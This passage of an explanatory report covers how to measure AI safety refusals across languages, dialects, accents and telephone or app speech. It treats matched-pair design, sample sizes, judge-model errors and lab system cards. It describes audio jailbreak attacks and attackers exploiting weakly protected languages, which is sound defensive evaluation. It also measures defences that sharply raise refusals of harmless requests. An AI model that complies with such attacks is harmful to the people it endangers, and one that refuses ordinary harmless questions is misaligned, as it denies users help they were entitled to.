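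No published study appears to have measured how translating requests first affects both kinds of error. In *AFRIGUARD*, most models classified requests better in English than in African languages, which suggests that translation could help. But the English versions were the originals, so those scores are close to what a perfect translator would achieve. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translating requests into English and the answers back made their smaller models' writing more fluent and correct in low-resource languages, but they did not test the effect on safety. Rewriting a dialect in standard English carries the same risk as translation, and also removes part of how the user chose to speak.

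The equivalent for speech is to transcribe the request and check the text. An accent or a silent recording then cannot affect the check, which may help the filter separate harmful from harmless requests when the sound has weakened the model's refusals. Transcription cannot restore a misheard word, and the filter cannot detect from the text that the speaker is a child.

### Changing a model's activations

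Developers can also adjust a model's internal state as it runs, without retraining it. If the model refuses when h · r > t, adding a fixed amount of the refusal direction, αr, to every request changes the condition to

h · r > t − α|r|².

This is the same as lowering the threshold. In this simple picture, steering towards refusal cannot improve separation, although using a different α for each language could make their thresholds more equal. The lower failure rate Ivanova found in Bashkir after steering is therefore not evidence that the model got better at recognising harm. Real models are more complicated. A small shift can also still be worthwhile if many harmful requests lie just below the threshold, as they apparently did in Kompella and Mahajan's test of Sarvam-30B.

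Steering can also target dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the audit that found a preference for standard English, tested this by adding the dialect direction to four layers of each of six models. After a passage in African American English, the steered models chose a continuation in the same dialect 50% to 66% of the time, a rise of 18 to 24 percentage points. The share of posts given the same mood label in African American English and standard English rose by 4 to 14 points. Retraining a small part of each model produced smaller gains on both measures.

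The side effects were mostly small. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Perplexity on standard English, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 5% for five models but by 19.4% for Phi-3. Three native speakers from the research team, who did not know which text was which, preferred the dialect in the steered continuation 73.0% of the time and the dialect in the original 9.8% of the time.

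The experiment did not test refusals. Steering pushes a model's state further towards dialect, so if dialect makes a model refuse less, steering might make it refuse even less. Anyone who uses steering for fairness should retest the model on both harmful and harmless requests afterwards.

### Defences for speech

Two quick defences for speech models, a guard model and a cautious system prompt, do little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested both on ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests, and also applied several kinds of attack to the harmful ones.

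| Defence | Unsafe answers: plain requests | Unsafe answers: average under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| Guard model | 4.4% | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Cautious system prompt | 0.3% | 6.4% | 46.1% |

Both defences made the models safer by making them refuse more requests overall, including many more harmless ones. Using the average under attack, d′, which measures how well the models separate harmful from harmless requests, is about 1.6 without a defence, 1.5 with the guard and 1.6 with the prompt, so almost all of the change is in the threshold for refusing. With plain requests, the prompt raised d′ from 2.4 to 2.8. These are averages over ten models and one set of synthetic recordings, so individual models may differ.

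The guard added only 0.14 seconds to each check, and blocked requests finished sooner because the main model did not have to answer them. The larger drawback is that the guard would block nearly a third of callers with ordinary questions if their requests resembled the ones in this test.

Cleaning up the audio could improve separation if noise is hiding words. Feng and colleagues describe methods that alter recordings to disrupt attacks, not to help ordinary callers on bad lines. The evidence for clean-up on ordinary calls concerns transcription and turn-taking, and it is mixed. One of Zolkepli's filters made telephone transcripts much worse, but his best filter greatly reduced interruptions by other voices. Replacing noise with silence may not restore refusals, since in *RedVox* a silent recording weakened them slightly more than a noisy one.

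### Asking the user to repeat or clarify

Asking the user to repeat a request gives the model new evidence, which a filter or a stricter prompt cannot do. In signal detection theory, averaging two independent observations of equal quality multiplies d′ by √2. In the invented example, d′ on the noisy line was 1.68, and one repetition would raise it to 2.38. With the same balanced threshold, the model would refuse 88% of harmful requests instead of 80%, and 12% of harmless ones instead of 20%.

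That estimate is optimistic, because the two hearings are rarely independent. Noise from a passing lorry will probably be gone the second time, but a model that mishears a word because of the speaker's accent may mishear it again. A specific question, such as "Did you say fifteen or fifty grams?", reduces this problem somewhat by prompting the speaker to use different sounds. Asking the speaker to type or spell the word may work better still.

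Asking the user to clarify does not help when a model confidently mishears "poison" as "feed", because the model detects no ambiguity to ask about. It also does not help when the model understands the request but has only a weak tendency to refuse it, as may be the case for Grok in English.

No published study appears to have measured how clarifying questions change refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Such a study should also count how often each group of speakers has to repeat themselves. An assistant could refuse all groups at the same rate and still be much more tiring for people with one accent if it questions them in every call and everyone else once a week.

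## How should a safety evaluation be divided by input condition?

Suppose a South African company runs an assistant for pet owners that answers in English, Afrikaans, Zulu and Xhosa. People speak to it by telephone, through an app or in voice notes. The company wants to know whether, whoever is speaking, the assistant refuses to help poison a neighbour's dog and helps an owner whose dog has been poisoned. It needs separate results for each stratum, meaning each input condition or combination of conditions, because a single overall refusal rate cannot show this.

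The work goes in this order:

1. Choose strata from the people who use the system and from the conditions that someone could easily misuse.
2. Write harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them.
3. Make matched pairs, in which the same request reaches the same model under two conditions.
4. Have native speakers check that both versions mean the same thing.
5. Collect several answers to each version.
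6. Compare the judge's labels with people's labels in every stratum.
7. Report each stratum with its interval, and the worst one by name.

Early mistakes usually survive the later steps. Ten answers to a mistranslated request are no better than one.

### Choosing the strata

Call records show which languages and channels customers use, but they leave out people who gave up because the assistant kept misunderstanding them. The company should also find out what its customers speak at home. It should add conditions that few customers use but that an attacker could switch to for free, since the risk of deliberate misuse depends on the weakest stratum. Because translation software is free, these conditions include every language the model understands, even those the company doesn't support.

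Official language support is a poor guide to which languages a safety evaluation can cover. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI safety institutes from eight countries and the European Union. Cantonese was not an officially supported language for either model, but both handled it well enough for the Canadian team to test their safety in it.

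A stratum needs a more precise definition than the name of a language. The Canadian team used Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some requests were no longer harmful. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. The team advises future testers to consider region and culture when building a test set.

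### Making the pairs match

Measuring separation (d′) and the refusal threshold (c) in a stratum requires both harmful and harmless requests, and the two sets should be similar in subject and wording. For example, a harmless question about a dog that has eaten rat poison is a harder test for the assistant than one about dog walking. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used the same workflow to translate its safety and over-refusal sets, which makes it less likely that a difference in translation will be mistaken for a difference in caution.

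Vij and colleagues recommend adapting requests to each culture instead of translating them literally. An English name left in a Farsi sentence, for example, turns the request into a mixture of two languages. But the more an evaluator adapts a request, the less it matches the original. The company could use closely translated pairs to measure the effect of language, and requests written by Zulu speakers to estimate how often the assistant fails on what they ask. It can also translate the Zulu speakers' requests into English to create a second set of pairs.

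Native speakers need to check both sets. In the joint test, machine translation into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. A good check is to show a native speaker only the translated request and ask what the writer wants and whether an assistant should help. If the speaker's answers do not fit the original request, the pair is invalid.

The two inputs in a pair should also differ in only one respect. If a Zulu speaker records on a cheap phone and an English speaker in a studio, the evaluator has changed the language, the voice and the microphone together. An evaluator can compare languages by having one bilingual person record both versions, and compare channels by passing a copy of the same recording through a telephone codec.

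Accents and dialects are harder, because one person or one phrase cannot stand for either. Suppose equally natural ways of phrasing an instruction in a dialect move the refusal rate up or down with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With m phrasings, the evaluator cannot know the dialect's average effect more precisely than about

±1.96 × 4/√m points,

however many requests follow each phrasing. That is ±7.8 points with one phrasing and ±2.5 with ten. Haq and Saldías had over 2,000 sentence fragments but only one instruction per dialect, so their large sample could not reduce this uncertainty. The same arithmetic applies to the number of speakers with each accent.

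Synthetic voices cost less than recordings of people, but a hundred voices from the same software share its faults. Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices for the accents in *τ-Voice* and call the results "indicative rather than definitive". Such voices are useful for deciding which accents to study, but conclusions about people with those accents require recordings of real speakers.

### Asking people to record harmful requests

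Collecting real voices means asking people to say things that could embarrass or endanger them if the recordings leaked. For *RedVox*, Savoldi and colleagues let participants agree to take part without agreeing to publication, and participants could withdraw at any time. Each participant had about 30 to 40 items, could skip any of them, and had a channel for raising concerns. The researchers encouraged short sessions with breaks, treated the recordings as personal data under European law, and submitted the project to an independent ethics committee.

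Despite these precautions, 61.5% of participants said in a questionnaire afterwards that they were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, even though all of them researched speech or AI safety. Most said they felt, or probably felt, more responsible for a harmful request when they spoke it than when they wrote it. About 62% feared, or probably feared, that someone would identify their voice. Some had trouble finding a private place to record.

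Almost half of the participants wanted software to disguise their voices. That would protect them, but it could also remove the accent the evaluator wants to test. Savoldi and colleagues suggest a platform where developers submit their models, so the recordings never have to be released, but they lacked the long-term funding to run one. A company with its own assistant could also keep the recordings private by testing in-house and publishing only the results.

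### When the information is missing: TRACE

In September 2026, Ivry and colleagues published TRACE, a workflow for testing voice agents in bad acoustic conditions. It is named after its five steps: Task, Recording, Acoustics, Comparison and Effects. Their example is a caller who wants to send a package to fifteen Oak Street.

In the Task step, the evaluator sets the rules before any test. The agent must place exactly one order for 15 Oak Street, using a number the caller has given. It may not guess, and a wrong order breaks the rules even if the agent later cancels it. In the Recording step, the evaluator takes a recording of the request and marks where "fifteen" begins and ends. In the Acoustics step, the evaluator keeps the original and makes a copy in which silence replaces that word, as if the line had dropped out. In the Comparison step, the evaluator gives each version to the same agent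 in a fresh conversation, with the same settings and the same rules for how the caller replies. In the Effects step, the evaluator counts completed tasks, broken rules, recoveries and extra work for the caller.

The right behaviour depends on what the altered recording still contains. If noise makes "fifteen" harder to hear but leaves it recognisable, the agent should act as it would on the original. If the word is gone and nothing else reveals the number, the agent should ask. An alteration can also change the correct answer, such as when the task is to count the speakers and someone adds a voice to the recording.

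| Recording | What happens | Correct order in the end | Rule broken | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent orders correctly at once | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original | The agent orders wrongly, the caller objects, and the agent replaces the order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number removed | The agent asks, gets the number and orders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number removed | The agent asks and the caller gives up | No | No | No |
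| Number removed | The agent guesses "fifteen" and orders | Yes | Yes | No |

The lucky guess counts as a failure because the same agent would send other packages to the wrong house. Ivry and colleagues use hypothetical results for ten recordings to show how the scores add up. In this example, removing the number from the audio lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, raises the share of conversations with a broken rule from 10% to 20%, and raises the average number of extra replies from the caller from 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers have not yet tried TRACE on a range of real agents.

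A refusal test needs the same distinction. If noise covers the word "please" in a request for help with poisoning a neighbour's dog, the purpose is still clear and the model should refuse. If it covers "poison", the model receives only "How do I … my neighbour's dog without getting caught?", and asking the caller what they mean is a reasonable response. An evaluator should not count that question as a safety failure, because the harmful word was inaudible. To identify such cases, people who have not seen the script can listen to the degraded recordings and write down what the caller wants. Requests whose purpose they cannot determine belong in a separate set, where a clarifying question counts as correct.

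In the TRACE example, the caller's reply has no added noise. On a real bad line, the number might be lost again, so a test that degrades only the opening request will make recovery look easier than it is.

### How many pairs

Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests in English, and the company wants to detect a fall to 85% in Zulu. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. If it sends different requests in the two languages, it needs

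n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests in each, where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. This is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 per language and 1,360 in all.

Matched pairs need fewer, because only the pairs in which the decision changes affect the result. Let u be the share of pairs in which the model refuses in English but not in Zulu, and v the share in which it refuses only in Zulu. Then

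n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [u + v − (u − v)²] / (u − v)².

If 8% of decisions change one way and 3% the other, the fall is still five points, but about 340 pairs are enough. Fewer pairs are needed because the model's decisions in the two languages agree more often than they would by chance. If the decisions were unrelated, 13.5% would change one way and 8.5% the other, and the formula would again give about 680.

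Counting pairs also shows when changes in opposite directions cancel out. The Canadian team found that a model was about as likely to answer acceptably in English and unacceptably in Cantonese as the reverse. Most of these differences came from the content of the answers, not from inconsistent labelling.

For the strongest models, a five-point drop is very large. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles the share of harmful requests that get through, and a company would need about 2,300 independent requests per language to detect it.

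Many real tests are much smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, on 100 harmful requests in six languages, then dropped one group of requests because it measured capability instead of safety. Of the remaining 75, none got an unsafe answer in English, and between 5 and 8 did in each of the other languages. The gap is clear when those five languages are combined (35 of 375 against 0 of 75). The result for Tagalog alone, with 5 unsafe answers, is not quite significant, because five changes in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The 95% intervals for the rate of unsafe answers are roughly 3% to 15% for Tagalog and 5% to 20% for Swahili and Bengali, the two worst, so the test can't rank the five languages.

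Collecting several answers to each request reduces the number of pairs needed. The expression in square brackets, 0.1075 in the example, is the variance of the change within a pair. Suppose 0.06 of it comes from random variation between runs, and the rest from requests that the model really does treat differently in Zulu. With five answers per request in each language, the random part shrinks to 0.012, and the company needs about 190 pairs instead of 340. It has to collect about 1,900 answers instead of 680, but answers are usually cheaper than native speakers' time. Even with unlimited repetition, it would still need about 150 pairs, because repetition doesn't reduce the variation between requests.

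Zhang and colleagues compared Grok with other models across languages, using ten answers per request. They chose that number after simulating models that differed in one underlying trait. The strongest pattern in the simulated data explained only 24% of the variation with one answer per request, but 73% with ten.

### Sixty combinations

With five accents, three channels and four languages, the company has 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 cells. Comparing each of the other 59 with a reference cell, such as English in a mainstream accent through the app, takes 59 × 340 = 20,060 pairs for the harmful requests alone. If the company wants to limit the chance of any false alarm across all 59 comparisons to 5%, it needs about 750 pairs per cell instead of 340 with the simplest correction.

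The number of recordings is smaller, because software can produce all three channels from one recording. That leaves 20 combinations of accent and language, or 6,800 recordings. The company will have to choose 20 different accents, separately for each language, because a rural Zulu accent, for example, has no exact counterpart in Afrikaans.

A partial design cuts the work much further. The company can start from the reference cell and change one condition at a time, testing four other accents, two other channels and three other languages. These nine cells need 3,060 pairs. It can then add six combinations that it expects to be common or especially bad, such as Zulu over the telephone, which brings the total to 5,100 pairs.

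Testing conditions one at a time cannot show how they combine. For Google's agent in *τ-Voice*, the separate losses from noise, accents and turn-taking added up to 16 percentage points, and the combined loss was 15. For xAI's agent, the separate losses also added up to 16, but the combined loss was 10. Two identical runs of this test can differ by about as much as that 6-point gap, so the xAI result is weak evidence that the conditions offset each other, but it is still a good reason to test a few combinations directly.

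A hierarchical model offers another way to economise. It tests every cell lightly and lets each borrow information from the others. For example, it might treat the log-odds of refusal as

μ + accent + channel + language + cell,

where μ is the overall level, the next three terms apply wherever that condition occurs, and the last is whatever is peculiar to one combination. The model assumes that these peculiarities are mostly small, and pulls each cell's result towards the value that the other terms predict.

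Suppose each cell gets only 60 pairs, or 3,540 in total. The measured fall in one cell is 12 points, with a standard error of 4.2. The accent, channel and language terms predict a fall of 6, and the true peculiarities of cells have a standard deviation of 3 points. The measurement then gets a weight of

3² / (3² + 4.2²) ≈ 0.33,

so the estimate is 6 + 0.33 × (12 − 6), or about 8 points.

Such a model is usually more accurate across all the cells, but it can hide an unusually bad one, because it would shrink even a real fall of 20 points towards its prediction. Zhang's team reduced this risk with a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most of the effects for particular requests and languages close to zero but leaves large ones in place if the data support them. Their model could still predict safe and unsafe answers fairly well in a language left out of its data, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5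 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that results in some languages help predict results in others, but such predictions do not replace retesting the worst cells with the full number of pairs.

### Checking the judge in every stratum

A judge model that works well in English can create or hide a gap in measured safety between languages. In the joint test, the judge's labels differed from human labels on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. The amount of training data in a language is evidently a poor guide to the judge's accuracy. Some of the variation may come from the human labelling, since each institute labelled its own languages, mostly with few annotators.

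The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the test.

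Agreement can look high even when a judge misses many unsafe answers, because unsafe answers are rare. Let s be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge will report

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the assistant gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Zulu, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in both. If the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Zulu, the measured unsafe rates will be 10.4% in English and 6.9% in Zulu. The assistant will look safer in Zulu, although its true rate is the same in both languages.

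An evaluator who knows s and f for each stratum can reverse the formula to recover the true rate. But a random sample of 50 Zulu answers would contain only about five unsafe ones, too few to estimate s. People should label extra answers that the judge flagged or found borderline, along with some that it passed, and the evaluator should weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If time is short, people should check more answers in the strata where the judge is weakest rather than the same number everywhere.

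Speech adds another source of judging error. In *RedVox*, the judge read an automatic transcript of each spoken request, because judges that listen to audio still perform poorly. If the transcriber makes more errors on one accent, the judge may assess the answer against a request the speaker didn't make. When speakers read from a script, the evaluator can give the judge the script instead.

### What laboratories and institutes do

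The large laboratories already do several of these things. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and gives a margin of error for most rates. Without a system prompt, the model avoided assisting with harm in its answers to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In the consumer app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, it avoided assisting with harm for 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

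But these rates combine all seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of requests, a combined failure rate of 5.33% could mean no failures in six languages and a 37% failure rate in the seventh. The app's combined rate of 0.47% is more reassuring, because on the same assumption the failure rate in any one language could be at most 3.3%. In July, Anthropic also reported Claude Opus 5's results in the same seven languages as one combined rate. The seven are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so neither set of results shows how the models behave in languages with very little training data.

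OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from users and human testers. Requests from real use contain the spelling, dialect and mixed languages that translated test sets lack, and a developer could sort them by input condition. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), by outside researchers, compared seven leading models from several developers and included tests in 18 languages.

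The government institutes went further by reporting each language separately. Their joint test used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute led the work and ran both models in all ten languages, while the others helped with translation and labelled answers in their own languages. Partway through, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category. In every language, the share of acceptable answers was within about 10 to 15% of the share in English. On privacy, however, the share in English was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

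The report discloses more of its weaknesses than most do. It used a single run per language, apart from some early checks, although it recommends several. It does not identify which results came from Mistral Large and which from Gemma 2, the two models it tested, so a buyer could not use the results to choose between them. Both models are now old.

It also matters who runs the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the three joint exercises that the institutes' network has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling answers to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. Kenyan researchers could therefore contribute Kiswahili tests but might be unable to repeat them when a new model came out. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators also need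 control over priorities, methods and publication. That control would let the people who know an input condition best decide whether to test it.

### Reporting the results

The worst result among the strata is partly due to chance, so it tends to exaggerate how poorly the assistant performs there. Suppose the assistant refuses exactly 90% of harmful requests in all 60 cells. With 340 requests in each cell and independent chance errors, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 86%. With 75 requests it would be about 82%. Corrections for multiple comparisons, like the one Ray's team applied to its significance tests, reduce false alarms but do not remove this exaggeration. Evaluators can avoid it by picking the worst stratum with one set of requests and measuring it again with another.

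The table uses invented numbers to show how the company might report six of its strata. Each stratum contains the same 340 harmful and 340 harmless requests, and the brackets give 95% intervals. The unsafe rates are corrected for the judge's errors, but the intervals do not include the uncertainty in that correction.

| Stratum | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Safe by accident | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers the judge caught |
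|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, app (reference) | 2.9% (1.6–5.3) | 0.9% | 4.1% (2.5–6.8) | 95% |
| English, telephone | 3.5% (2.0–6.1) | 5.0% | 7.1% (4.8–10.3) | 94% |
| Afrikaans, app | 4.1% (2.5–6.8) | 1.5% | 4.4% (2.7–7.2) | 93% |
| Xhosa, app | 9.1% (6.5–12.7) | 5.9% | 5.9% (3.8–8.9) | 82% |
| Zulu, app | **10.9% (8.0–14.6)** | 4.1% | 5.0% (3.1–7.9) | 80% |
| Zulu, telephone | 10.0% (7.2–13.6) | 12.1% | **12.9% (9.8–16.9)** | 78% |
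| Zulu, app, repeated with 340 new harmful requests | 9.4% (6.7–13.0) | 4.4% | Not repeated | 81% |

The company would report Zulu through the app as the worst stratum for unsafe answers, at 9.4% on the new requests. It would add that Xhosa and Zulu over the telephone may be just as bad, since the intervals overlap. In the original 340 pairs, 32 requests got an unsafe answer only in Zulu and 5 only in English, a difference of 7.9 percentage points (4.5 to 11.3). The worst stratum for over-refusal is Zulu over the telephone, where the assistant refuses to answer about one in eight people who ask a harmless question.
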